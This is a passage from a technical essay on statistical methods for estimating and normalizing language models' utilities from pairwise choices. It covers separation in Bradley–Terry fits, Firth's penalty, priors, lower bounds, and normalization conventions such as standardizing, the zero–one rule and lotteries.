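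Software may give no warning when an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, using the standard regression function in the statistical language R. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The program reported their strength as −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 844.97, and printed no warning. Both numbers should be infinite. With a standard error that large, the usual significance test finds no evidence that the two teams differ, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games.

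In Mazeika and colleagues' design, each of the 500 outcomes appears in about 36 pairs, which gives roughly 720 answers per outcome. If a model rejects an asteroid impact in all of them, the best-fitting utility for the impact is minus infinity, however mixed the model's answers about other outcomes are.

### How close models come to unanimity

Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, against 58.7% for random answers. This average gives only a rough idea of how common unanimous pairs are, because it is compatible with very different amounts of separation. GPT-4o might have split its answers 18 to 2 on nearly every pair, with hardly any unanimous. Or it might have been unanimous on about three-quarters of the pairs and answered the rest at random, which also averages about 90%. A study that reports average confidence should therefore also report the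 share of unanimous pairs and whether Ford's condition holds.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that average confidence rises with model size, and that the chance of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes falls below 1% in the largest models. Consistent answers without cycles produce separation, so utility gaps are hardest to measure in the models whose preferences look most coherent. Buchanan and Foster found in 2026 that transitivity held perfectly or almost perfectly in their twelve models, though they tested only choices between portfolios. If confidence keeps rising and cycles keep getting rarer in newer models, separation will affect a growing share of comparisons.

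### How the settings of the fit determine the gap

A common way to get a finite gap from 20 identical answers is to add half a count to each side, as if the model had picked x 20.5 times and y 0.5 times. The odds are then 41 to 1, and the gap is ln 41, or 3.7. With 200 identical answers, the odds are 401 to 1 and the gap is 6.0. A researcher who asks one model 20 times and another 200 times would report a gap about 60% wider for the second, even if neither model ever varies its answer.

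Another way is to penalize large gaps by subtracting (λ/2)·gap² from the logarithm of the likelihood, where λ is a number that the researcher chooses. The best gap is then the one at which

20 · (1 − P) = λ · gap

where P is the predicted chance of picking x. The left side is the pull of the answers towards a wider gap, which weakens as P approaches 100%, and the right side is the pull of the penalty towards zero. The solution is 2.1 when λ is 1, and 5.8 when λ is 0.01.

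A researcher who uses neither method may still be limiting the gap unintentionally. Fitting programs typically start with all utilities near zero and adjust them in small steps, each proportional to the slope of the average log-likelihood. For a unanimous pair, that slope is 1 − P, so the steps shrink as the gap grows but never reach zero, and the reported gap depends on when the program stops. If each step is 0.01 times the slope, the gap is 2.2 after 1,000 steps and 4.6 after 10,000. Butler and Whelan note that infinite estimates are the usual reason a fitting procedure reaches its step limit.

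Clipping has a similar effect. Some programs replace a probability of 100% with a slightly smaller one, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the program clips the observed probability at 99%, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6.

| Treatment of a pair with 20 identical answers | Reported gap |
|---|---|
| Half a count added to each side | 3.7 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 2.1 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 3.9 |
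| Penalty with λ = 0.01 | 5.8 |
| Fit stopped after 1,000 steps | 2.2 |
| Fit stopped after 10,000 steps | 4.6 |
| Fit stopped after 100,000 steps | 6.9 |
| Probability clipped at 99% | 4.6 |
| Probability clipped at 99.9% | 6.9 |

The answers are the same in every row, yet the largest gap is more than three times the smallest. Li and Xu make the general point that a finite estimate does not show that the data were informative. When the answers remain separated, the size of the estimate depends mainly on the strength of the penalty or other constraint. Li and Xu also mention restricting utilities to a fixed range, which the researcher must choose in advance. If the largest gap allowed is 10, a unanimous pair will have a gap of 10.

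The fitted gap between the best two outcomes also depends on how many outcomes the study includes. Suppose a model ranks its outcomes deterministically, and the researcher compares each pair 20 times and adds half a count to each side. The gap is 3.7 with two outcomes, 3.0 with three, and 2.7 with four. Half a count out of 21 implies a 2.4% chance of reversal for every pair, even the best and worst outcomes, which forces the fitted utilities closer together.

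Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step. When the fit predicts with enough confidence which option would win in a pair the language model was never asked about, the researcher may add that winner to the data as a "pseudolabel" and refit. If the label counts as a certain win, refitting can instead widen the gaps between utilities, because the data now include one-sided answers that the model never gave. Comparisons of gap sizes should leave this step out.

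### What standardizing does not repair

The settings stretch or shrink the whole scale. Standardizing the utilities to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 removes this effect, but it can't recover the spacing of the outcomes.

If a model ranks three outcomes and is unanimous on every pair, a fit that treats all outcomes alike must place the middle outcome exactly halfway between the other two. Reversing the ranking changes the sign of every utility, but the data look the same, with the top outcome beating the other two 20–0 and the middle one beating the bottom one 20–0. The fit must therefore give the same utilities after the reversal, which is possible only if the middle outcome is at the midpoint. After standardizing, the utilities are −1, 0 and 1.

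This result doesn't depend on the model's real preferences. If the true utilities were 0, 9 and 10, with logistic noise of scale 0.1, the model would almost certainly give the same answer to each question all 20 times. The standardized true utilities would be −1.15, 0.48 and 0.67. The lower gap is nine times the upper one, but the fit makes them equal. True utilities of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 5 and 10, would give the same fit.

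With more outcomes, the spacing is no longer exactly even, but it still comes from the method. Adding half counts to four deterministically ranked outcomes gives gaps of 2.7, 2.4 and 2.7. The middle gap is narrower only because of its place in the list, so it is not evidence of a weaker preference between the middle two outcomes.

Standardizing can spread the problem to outcomes that were measured well. Suppose 499 outcomes have finite utilities with a standard deviation of 1, and one more outcome, which lost every comparison, has a utility of −10 or −20, depending on when the fit stopped. Dividing by the standard deviation of all 500 utilities shrinks the gaps between the other 499 by about 9% if that utility is −10 and 25% if it is −20.

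If a model answers every comparison deterministically and transitively, its answers give the order of its utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. They don't even determine the ratios between those gaps, which are unaffected by the choice of unit.

### Firth's penalty and explicit priors

If a study needs finite numbers for every model, a penalty with known properties is better than stopping the fit at an arbitrary point. The most widely used is Firth's penalized likelihood, which adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of a quantity that measures how informative the answers would be at the given utilities. For one pair asked 20 times, that quantity is 20·P(1 − P). It falls towards zero as P approaches 100%, so the penalty grows without limit and keeps the fitted gap finite. For a single pair, Firth's method is the same as adding half a count to each side, and gives a gap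 of 3.7 when all 20 answers agree. The two methods differ when there are more outcomes. For three deterministically ranked outcomes, Firth's method gives a gap of 3.7 between neighbours, while adding half a count to each side of every pair gives 3.0.

Kosmidis and Firth proved that this penalty produces finite estimates whenever the comparisons connect all the outcomes. The proof covers logistic and normal noise, so it applies to Bradley–Terry fits and to Thurstonian fits with a common noise level. It doesn't cover fits with a separate noise level for each outcome. Firth's method requires no choice of λ, so two groups that use it on the same answers will get the same utilities.

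However, Firth's method gives misleadingly precise results for very large gaps. Twenty answers can split in only 21 ways, from 0–20 to 20–0, so the estimate has a maximum. For a single pair, this maximum is 3.7 with a standard error of 1.5, and the usual 95% interval ends at 6.6. If the true gap is 7, the interval misses it for every possible set of answers. Kosmidis and Firth show that for any number of trials and any confidence level, some true values are so large that the interval never contains them.

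Political scientists have raised other objections to Firth's penalty. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) argues that it often adds too much information, giving smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical assumptions would. *Separation and rare events* shows that the penalized estimate can have the opposite sign from the association in the data when a dataset is large and both the outcome and the predictor are rare, as in records of conflicts between pairs of countries. This problem is unlikely in utility studies where every pair appears equally often, but it could arise if a researcher adds a term for a feature that few questions share.

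The alternative is to state a prior, a probability distribution for the gap that describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the answers. The penalty (λ/2)·gap² is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√λ, so a λ of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1 and a λ of 0.01 gives 10. The assumption is easier to judge when it is written as a prior. A standard deviation of 1 implies that gaps above 2 are rare, which is a poor assumption for a list that runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact.

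The prior still determines the upper end of the result. Rainey (2016), in *Technical Appendix for “Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models”*, proves that under separation the posterior distribution (the prior updated by the data) is proportional to the prior for large values. In the table of likelihoods, the likelihood of 20 identical answers is between 95% and 100% for any gap above 6, so multiplying the prior by it changes almost nothing. The answers can rule out small gaps, but they leave the relative plausibility of gaps of 10 and 20 almost unchanged.

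A researcher who uses a prior should apply the same one to every model, ask each model the same number of times, and repeat the analysis with a much wider and a much narrower prior. If a conclusion changes with the prior, it shouldn't be reported as a finding about the models. Similar estimates for two models also mean little if each model always gave the same answer. With a λ of 0.1, for example, models with true gaps of 8 and 80 would both almost certainly get an estimate of 3.9.

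### Getting more information from each comparison

Penalties and priors compensate for information that sampled answers lack, but answer probabilities can supply that information directly. Models with log-odds of 6 and 12 will both usually give the same answer in all 20 samples, but the gap between the two answers' next-token logits is twice as large in the second model.

Anyone who reads the scores directly should fit the log-odds rather than the probabilities, for example by least squares. A likelihood fit to the probabilities weights each pair by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an evenly balanced pair and 0.0003 at log-odds of 8. The lopsided pairs, which the scores were supposed to help with, would therefore have almost no effect on the fit. The scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, so the finite gap they give in place of an infinite one is specific to that prompt.

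If a company hides the scores but lets users set the temperature, raising the temperature can help. At log-odds of 6, a model gives a contrary answer about once in 400 trials. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds to 3, and 200 trials then contain nine or ten contrary answers on average. The researcher can estimate the halved log-odds from these trials and double the result. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first and the researcher estimates the log-odds separately for each order of the options. As Buchanan and Foster note, a higher temperature also moves probability to tokens outside the menu, so more replies will be neither "A" nor "B". Discarding those replies leaves the ratio between "A" and "B" unchanged.

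Researchers can also measure a large utility difference by adding intermediate outcomes, which requires no access to scores or temperature. Suppose a model always prefers saving a life to receiving $10. The researcher adds seven outcomes of intermediate value, spaced so that the model picks the better of two neighbours 80% of the time. Each step has log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so the eight steps add up to 11.1. Asking about each step 20 times takes 160 answers. If the researcher asked the direct question 160 times instead, the chance of even one contrary answer would be about 0.2%.

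However, errors add up along the chain. One step has a standard error of about 0.56, and the whole chain about 1.6. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes this effect for any layout of comparisons. In its bound, part of the error in the gap between two outcomes depends on the effective resistance between them, as if each compared pair were a wire in an electrical circuit. Wires in a row add resistance, and wires side by side reduce it. A second, separate chain of seven intermediate outcomes would lower the standard error from 1.6 to 1.1.

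Chains also require that the steps add up, and the evidence from portfolio choices in the previous section suggests that they may not. A direct choice between the two ends of the chain can't check the sum, because a model with log-odds of 11 would almost always give the same answer. The odds implied for that choice also depend on the assumed noise. Eight steps of 80% imply odds of about 65,000 to 1 with logistic noise, but more than 100 billion to 1 with normal noise. The total is eight times one step in both fits, so a researcher should report the gap as a multiple of one step and avoid converting it into a probability.

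The choice of intermediate outcomes matters most for models with very little noise. Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive procedure draws new pairs from the 10% with the smallest estimated utility gaps and the 20% whose outcomes have appeared least often. This makes mixed answers more likely, but a model may still switch abruptly from one option to the other, for example from choosing a car to choosing a sum of money as the sum rises. If its answers are unanimous just above and just below the switching point, testing more sums locates that point more precisely but still produces no measurable gap.

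### Reporting a one-sided bound

If none of these remedies is available, a researcher can still report a lower bound on the utility gap. A model that picks x with probability P will pick it 20 times in a row with probability P to the 20th power, which is below 5% whenever P is below 86.1%. Twenty identical answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the log-odds are at least ln(0.861/0.139), or about 1.8. They give no upper bound. With normal noise, the same 86.1% corresponds to a gap of at least 1.1 standard deviations of the noise in the difference. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so if a provider's results tend to persist from one call to the next, the samples need to be spread over time.

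| Identical answers | Gap after adding half a count to each side | Lower bound on the gap (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 out of 20 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 out of 100 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 200 out of 200 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The estimated gap and its lower bound both grow with the number of trials, but only the bound remains correct. Gaps of "at least 1.8" and "at least 4.2" can both be true of the same model, whereas estimates of 3.7 and 6.0 look like a disagreement. A bootstrap interval, which resamples the observed answers, doesn't help. If all 20 answers are identical, every resample is identical too, so the interval has zero width.

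Bounds are hard to use in later calculations. They have no mean or standard deviation, so a researcher can't standardize them, and the ratio of two lower bounds doesn't bound the ratio of the gaps. Lower bounds can be added along a ranking if the utilities fit the Bradley–Terry model. If x beats y and y beats z, each in 20 of 20 trials, the gap between x and z is at least 3.6, although the joint confidence may be as low as 90%.

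A bound is sometimes enough to compare two models. Suppose one model picks x over y in 1,400 of 2,000 trials, so its log-odds are close to 0.85, and another picks x in 20 of 20. The second model's log-odds are at least 1.8, so its gap is wider when each gap is measured in units of that model's own noise. If both models pick x in 20 of 20 trials, both gaps are at least 1.8, and the answers don't show which is wider.

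## Choosing a normalization

After fitting, the researcher still has to choose a zero point and a unit, because a model's choices leave both open. Every convention in common use subtracts one number from all of a model's utilities and divides the results by another:

normalized utility = (u − zero point) / unit

Dividing the utilities and the noise scale σ by the same unit leaves every predicted choice probability unchanged. Readers can convert a study's utilities from one convention to another if it also publishes σ, but not from the utilities alone.

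| Convention | Number subtracted | Number divided by | Meaning of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed at 1 | Any, often the mean | Noise scale σ | A gap the model respects 73.1% of the time (logistic noise) |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Mean of the list | Standard deviation of the list | A typical distance from the list's average |
| Worst 0, best 1 | Lowest utility | Highest minus lowest utility | The whole distance from worst to best |
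| One gap as the unit | Utility of a reference outcome | A gap the researcher chooses | The value of one particular improvement |
| Lotteries between fixed endpoints | Utility of the low endpoint | Gap between the endpoints | The gap between the endpoints, divided up by stated chances |

To compare the conventions, suppose three language models answer questions about the same three outcomes, called low, middle and high. Bradley–Terry fits with the noise fixed at 1 give utilities of 0, 1, 2 for model A, 0, 4, 8 for model B and 0, 2, 8 for model C. A and B are the invented models from the first section, with their utilities shifted so that the lowest outcome is at 0.

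| Convention | Fit A | Fit B | Fit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed at 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 2, 8 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| Worst 0, best 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Gap from low to middle as the unit | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Lotteries between low and high | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 1 |

A and B differ only when the noise is fixed at 1. C differs from A under every convention because the choice of zero point and unit doesn't change the ratio between the gaps. C's upper gap is three times its lower gap, while A's gaps are equal.

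The standard deviations here divide by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.82 for fit A. The examples in earlier sections divided by one less than that number, as many software packages do, which gives 1. The two versions differ by 0.1% with 500 outcomes but by 22% with three, so a study with a short list of outcomes should state which one it used.

### Noise fixed at 1

With the noise scale fixed at 1, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, utility gaps are log-odds. If the gap is 1, the odds of choosing the higher-utility option are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. If the gap is 2, they are about 7.39 to 1.

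This convention suits questions about what a model will do. If a hospital wants to know how often a model will put a patient's safety ahead of a deadline, a utility gap of 4 implies that it will do so 98.2% of the time. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the gap comes from a strong preference or from consistent answers.

The convention misleads readers who take the gap between two utilities as the strength of a preference, because lower noise widens the gaps just as stronger preferences would. Two studies of the same model could report gaps that differ nearly twofold just because they worded Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions differently.

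Fixing the noise at 1 for every outcome also assumes that all outcomes are equally ambiguous. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone expected judgments of an ambiguous item to be noisier than those of a clearly defined one. Choices involving such an item are closer to 50–50, and a fit with equal noise can represent this only by moving the item's utility towards the middle of the list.

### Mean 0 and standard deviation 1

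Standardizing fitted utilities removes differences in overall scale between models. It is useful for checking whether two models space the same outcomes in the same way. Because it gives every model's utilities the same spread, it can't show that one model has stronger preferences than another across all the outcomes.

Standardizing gives fitted utilities a standard deviation of 1 even when the model has no preferences. If we standardized the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their random model, we would scale up sampling error to that size. On a chart, the random model's outcomes would then look as far apart as GPT-4o's. A researcher should therefore check that a fit predicts unseen choices before standardizing it.

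The unit also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to fit A, such as an asteroid impact, with a utility of −20. The standard deviation rises from 0.82 to 9.12, so the gap between the low and middle outcomes falls from 1.22 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the model's preference between them hasn't changed.

| Convention | Gap from low to middle in fit A | The same gap after adding an outcome at −20 |
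|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Worst 0, best 1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Gap from low to middle as the unit | 1 | 1 |
| Lotteries between low and high | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Giving both models the same list doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose we add the asteroid impact to fit B as well, and it also comes out at −20. Relative to the gaps between the other outcomes, the asteroid is only a quarter as bad in B as in A. After standardizing, the gap between low and middle is 0.37 standard deviations in B and 0.11 in A. The two models still space the three original outcomes in the same proportions, so this apparent disagreement about them comes entirely from the disagreement about the asteroid.

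One remedy is to choose a core set of outcomes in advance, without extremes, and compute the mean and standard deviation from that set alone. Other outcomes get values on this scale without affecting it. In fit A, with the three original outcomes as the core, the asteroid impact has a utility of −25.7 and the gaps between adjacent core outcomes stay at 1.22. A value that large is awkward to plot, but it is a fair description of the fit.

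### The scale in *Utility Engineering*

Many later studies compare their results with those of Mazeika and colleagues, so it matters which normalization convention those results use. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* gives the Thurstonian formula and the pair-selection procedure, but its description of the fit doesn't specify a zero point or a unit.

Two details elsewhere in the paper are clues to the normalization. In an appendix on robustness, the researchers compare their utilities with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution between −3 and 3, a range chosen to match the scale of their real results. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme of 500 normally distributed utilities lie close to −3 and 3. If the researchers had instead fixed σ at 1 for every outcome, GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% would require the utilities to have a standard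 deviation of a little over 3, and the extremes would be near −10 and 10.

The other clue is that the public re-implementation of the method described in the first section standardizes the utilities at every step of the fit, though it may differ from the original procedure.

The evidence therefore favours a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this is an inference. Anyone who wants to reuse Mazeika and colleagues' utilities should confirm the rule in their published code.

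The unit affects one of Mazeika and colleagues' main results, that models' values converge. They grouped each model with the four models closest to it in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For each outcome, they computed the standard deviation of the five models' utilities, and they averaged these over outcomes. This measure of disagreement falls steeply as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −97.6%. If the utilities are standardized, a lower value means that the models agree more closely about where outcomes lie relative to one another. If the noise were fixed at 1, the more consistent models would have more widely spread utilities, which would raise the measure even if the models agreed just as closely.

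### Worst 0 and best 1

Another common choice is to give each model's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Each remaining utility is then a fraction of the distance from worst to best. In fit C, the middle outcome is at 0.25, a quarter of the way up. Adding paraphrases of an outcome changes the standard deviation but not this scale. If the high outcome appears five times in fit A, the standardized gap between low and middle grows from 1.22 to 1.37.

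Normalizing by the lowest and highest utilities makes two outcomes determine the scale for all the others, and those two are usually estimated least accurately. If a model rejects its worst outcome in every comparison, the length of the whole scale depends on the settings of the fit. The worst and best outcomes may also differ between models, so a utility of 0 might stand for an asteroid impact in one fit and for being shut down in another.

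Economists call this the "zero–one rule". They and philosophers have argued about it for decades because they face the same problem when they compare people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, assesses it alongside several alternatives. They focus mainly on a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and needs to put each theory's ranking of actions on a common scale to weigh the theories against each other.

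The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the zero–one rule for this purpose, so that the best available action counts the same in every theory, and so does the worst. The economist Amartya Sen had already objected that other rules look just as fair, such as giving the worst option 0 and making all the utilities add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalize the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the maximum and the mean.

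Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that we can test the rules on cases. Suppose one model is nearly indifferent among nine outcomes but strongly disfavors a tenth, while another is nearly indifferent among nine but strongly favors the tenth. One utility function is the other turned upside down, so a fair rule should treat their gaps as equally wide. If we equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum, as Sepielli suggests, the first model's gap becomes nine times as wide as the second's. Sen's suggestion has the opposite bias.

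The zero–one rule passes this test but fails another. Suppose one model puts five of ten outcomes at 0 and five at 1, while another puts one at 0, one at 1 and eight at 0.5. The rule makes both scales equally long, so the first model's gaps are much wider on most pairs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a person with 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with bounded value. Under the zero–one rule, a lie that saves her family from a murderer is as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is on the second. She therefore shouldn't lie, which they find incredible.

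They prefer rules that equalize a measure of spread across all the outcomes. The most familiar measure is the variance, and equalizing it is the same as dividing by the standard deviation. Another is the mean difference, which is the average distance between two different outcomes, and a third is the average distance from the median. The table shows the distance between the worst and best outcomes for the two invented models when each measure is set to 1.

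| Measure of spread set to 1 | Two camps of five | One worst, one best, eight between |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Mean difference | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean distance from the median | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour the variance because it is the only rule they could derive from reasonable assumptions in both of their formal approaches. This gives some support to standardizing language models' utilities. A measure of spread uses every outcome, so it depends less on the two extremes than the zero–one rule does. The asteroid example shows that it still depends on them a good deal.

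### What equal spread is for

The argument for normalizing by variance rests on the principle of equal say, which holds that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision. A researcher who averages the utilities of several models has a similar aim. If the utilities were not scaled to a common spread, the most consistent model would dominate the average.

But giving theories equal influence does not measure how they compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three ways to understand a normalization: as a claim that the theories really have equal spreads, as a way to decide fairly by setting their spreads equal whatever the truth, or as a common scale where there is no fact about how the theories compare. They do not choose among the three, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories actually compare.

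Claiming that one model's utility gaps are wider than another's requires the first of these, which standardizing assumes and so can't establish. After standardizing, we can say that the middle outcome lies lower in C's ranking than in A's, relative to the outcomes around it, but not that C cares more or less than A about the list as a whole.

The philosophers also had to decide which options to compute the spread over. A narrow rule uses only the options in the decision at hand, while a broad rule uses every option the person might face, weighted by its probability. They show that any narrow rule can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under a narrow rule, some decisions also can't matter more than others according to a theory. The corresponding mistake with language models is to standardize each short list separately and then compare gaps between lists. In the asteroid example, this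 would give gaps of 1.22 and 0.11 for the same two outcomes in the same model.

A broad rule requires someone to specify the weights. In a study of a language model, the list of outcomes sets them implicitly. A list with 50 sentences about money and one about asteroids gives money 50 times the weight, and it would be better to choose the weights deliberately. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, instead puts the weights on the policies an agent could follow. Each utility function then becomes a random variable whose value depends on the policy, and we can normalize its range, variance or mean difference. Armstrong leaves out any utility function that has the same value under every policy, because the agent's behaviour can't affect it. His approach is difficult to apply to a model that only answers questions about imagined outcomes, since such a model has no clear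 set of policies, but it would fit a study of AI agents that act in an environment.

### One gap as the measuring unit

A researcher can also choose one improvement and measure every other gap against it. The formula is

normalized utility = (u(x) − u(r)) / (u(s) − u(r))

where r and s are two reference outcomes, such as receiving $10 and receiving $5,000. It takes two, because a single reference outcome fixes only the zero point. The result is a number with a plain meaning, such as "this outcome is as far above $10 as $5,000 is, three times over". The unit doesn't depend on the rest of the list, so adding an asteroid impact changes nothing.

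This convention suits questions about trade-offs within one model, and it underlies exchange rates between goods. It can also be used to compare models if there is good reason to think they value the reference improvement equally. That assumption needs defending, because language models have no obvious use for $5,000, and some may treat the question as a matter of principle and others as play-acting. If the models assume different backgrounds, that would also affect every number on the scale.

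The choice of reference gap can decide which model looks more extreme, even though the ratio between each model's gaps stays the same. If the gap from low to middle is the unit, the gap from middle to high is 1 for A and 3 for C, so C appears to have wider gaps. If the gap from middle to high is the unit, the gap from low to middle is 1 for A and 0.33 for C, so A appears to have wider gaps.

Small reference gaps are the main practical danger. If a model barely distinguishes $10 from $5,000, the denominator is close to zero, and estimating it as 0.2 instead of 0.1 halves every other number on the scale. If sampling error makes the gap negative, the order of outcomes reverses. The reference gap should be large enough to measure well, but not so large that the model always gives the same answer. It should also have the same sign in every model.

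### Lotteries between fixed endpoints

The conventions so far rescale numbers that the researcher has already fitted, so they inherit any faults in the fit. A lottery gives the researcher a way to measure the spacing of outcomes directly. It works as follows:

1. Choose a low and a high endpoint, for example receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. Every model in the study should clearly prefer the high one. Give the low endpoint a utility of 0 and the high one a utility of 1.
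2. Take an outcome between them, such as receiving a kayak. Ask the model to choose between the kayak for certain and a lottery with a chance p of $500,000 and a chance 1 − p of $10.
3. Repeat the question with different values of p, in both orders and with many samples.
4. Find the value of p at which the model picks the kayak half the time. That value is the kayak's utility.

The last step relies on expected utility, the rule that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This lottery's utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If the model is indifferent between the kayak and this lottery when p = 0.3, the kayak's utility is 0.3.

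With logistic noise, the log-odds of picking the kayak are (u − p)/σ, where u is the kayak's utility. They are zero when p equals u, whatever σ is, so the noise affects only how steeply the choices change around that point. The table shows how often each of the three invented models picks its middle outcome over the lottery.

| Chance of the high outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
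| 0% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 25% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 11.9% |
| 75% | 37.8% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 26.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Models A and B both cross 50% at a chance of one half, so the middle outcome has a utility of 0.5 for both. B's choices change four times as steeply in log-odds because its noise scale is 0.125 on this scale, while A's is 0.5. Model C crosses 50% at a chance of one quarter, so the middle outcome has a utility of 0.25 for C.

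The lotteries give these invented models the same utilities as the zero–one rule because the models follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. For a real model, the two methods can differ. An ordinary fit infers the spacing of outcomes from how often the model's choices contradict each other, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the noise. The crossing point stays the same for any noise that favours neither option.

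Lotteries also work when there is no noise. In the previous section, a model with utilities of 0, 9 and 10 always gave the same answer to the same question, and the fit could only place the middle outcome halfway between the others. With lotteries, the model would pick the middle outcome whenever the lottery's chance of the best outcome was below 90%, and the lottery whenever it was above. The researcher can start at 50% and halve the remaining interval with each question. Seven questions locate the switch to within one percentage point.

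Noise still affects precision. With 20 answers at the crossing point, the standard error of the estimated utility is about 0.45σ, which is 0.22 for model A and 0.06 for model B. A therefore needs 16 times as many answers as B for the same precision.

### What lotteries assume

The method assumes that the model takes stated probabilities at face value. Suppose a model instead treats a probability of p as p², so that a 50% chance of the high outcome counts as 25%. If its middle outcome has a true utility of 0.5, the model is indifferent when p is about 71%, and the researcher records 0.71. More samples won't reveal the error, because the model's answers are consistent.

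A further question can reveal that a model squares its chances. If the middle outcome were really worth 0.71, a lottery with equal chances of the middle and high outcomes would be worth 0.855, so the model should be indifferent between that lottery and an 85.5% chance of the high outcome. The model that squares its chances values the lottery at 0.63 and the 85.5% chance at 0.73, so it would usually choose the latter. Asking each model a few such questions shows whether a single utility function can account for its choices between lotteries.

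People violate the expected utility rule in well-known ways, such as in the choices the economist Maurice Allais collected in the 1950s. Language models seem to follow it better as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of −87.4% between MMLU scores and the mean error in models' utilities for lotteries. The errors on their chart still range from about 0.3 to about 1.0. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, even the smallest error is almost a third of a standard deviation. Some of that is probably sampling error, but the errors are too large to take expected utility for granted.

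Three practical problems remain:

- A model that answers "A" whenever two options are close in value will have a pooled share of 50% over a range of chances. The researcher should report both ends of that range, not a single crossing point.
- Extreme endpoints squeeze everything else together. If the low endpoint is an asteroid impact at −20 in fit A, the original low and middle outcomes have utilities of 0.909 and 0.955, and the model has to treat a 91% chance differently from a 95% chance. It is better to use moderate endpoints and give outcomes outside them utilities below 0 or above 1.
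- A stated lottery over a catastrophe may prompt a refusal or a stock answer about the value of life. The crossing point then measures how the model responds to the question and not how it values the outcome.

Even a perfect lottery measurement doesn't give two models a common unit of utility. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make this point about people whose choices between lotteries follow expected utility exactly. Their utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's gap between coffee and tea is twice Bob's gap between beer and vodka. For language models, lotteries show that the kayak's utility is 30% of the way from that of $10 to that of $500,000 for one model and 60% for another, but not whether the difference between $10 and $500,000 matters equally to both.

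### Estimating noise and utility together

In the table of lottery choices, the crossing point gives the utility and the steepness gives the noise. Two papers from 2026 use this to estimate both at once by fixing the ends of the utility scale and leaving the noise scale free.

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* models a single decision-maker who chooses between lotteries over amounts of money. It fixes the utility of the smallest amount at 0 and that of the largest at 1. The value of a lottery is its expected utility plus Gumbel noise of unknown scale σ. The method finds the utility function and σ that make the observed choices most likely. It also requires utility to rise with the amount, with each extra dollar adding less, and limits how steeply it can rise. These constraints help when there are few answers. They make sense for money but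 not for a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid impact, because those items have no numerical order. A study of such a list could still fix the endpoints and estimate the noise scale without the other constraints.

Fixing the noise scale σ at a convenient value after fixing the endpoints would be a mistake. For example, suppose an outcome has a true utility of 0.6 and the model's σ is 0.1. When the model chooses between this outcome and lotteries with 40% and 50% chances of the high endpoint, it picks the outcome 88.1% and 73.1% of the time, respectively.

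| Noise scale in the fit | Estimated utility |
|---|---|
| Free (estimated as 0.1) | 0.60 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.74 |

The log-odds are 2 and 1, so they fall by 1 for each 10 points of chance and reach zero at 60%. If σ is free, the fit reproduces this line, but if σ is fixed at the wrong value, the slope is wrong and the estimated utility shifts to compensate. Using one σ for all models would therefore bias the estimates differently for consistent and inconsistent models. The bias also depends on which lotteries the researcher offers. If they include 70% and 80% chances as well, the errors on the two sides of 60% cancel, and every value of σ gives a utility of 0.60. A good design therefore puts lotteries on both sides of the point where the log-odds are zero, even if the fit leaves σ free.

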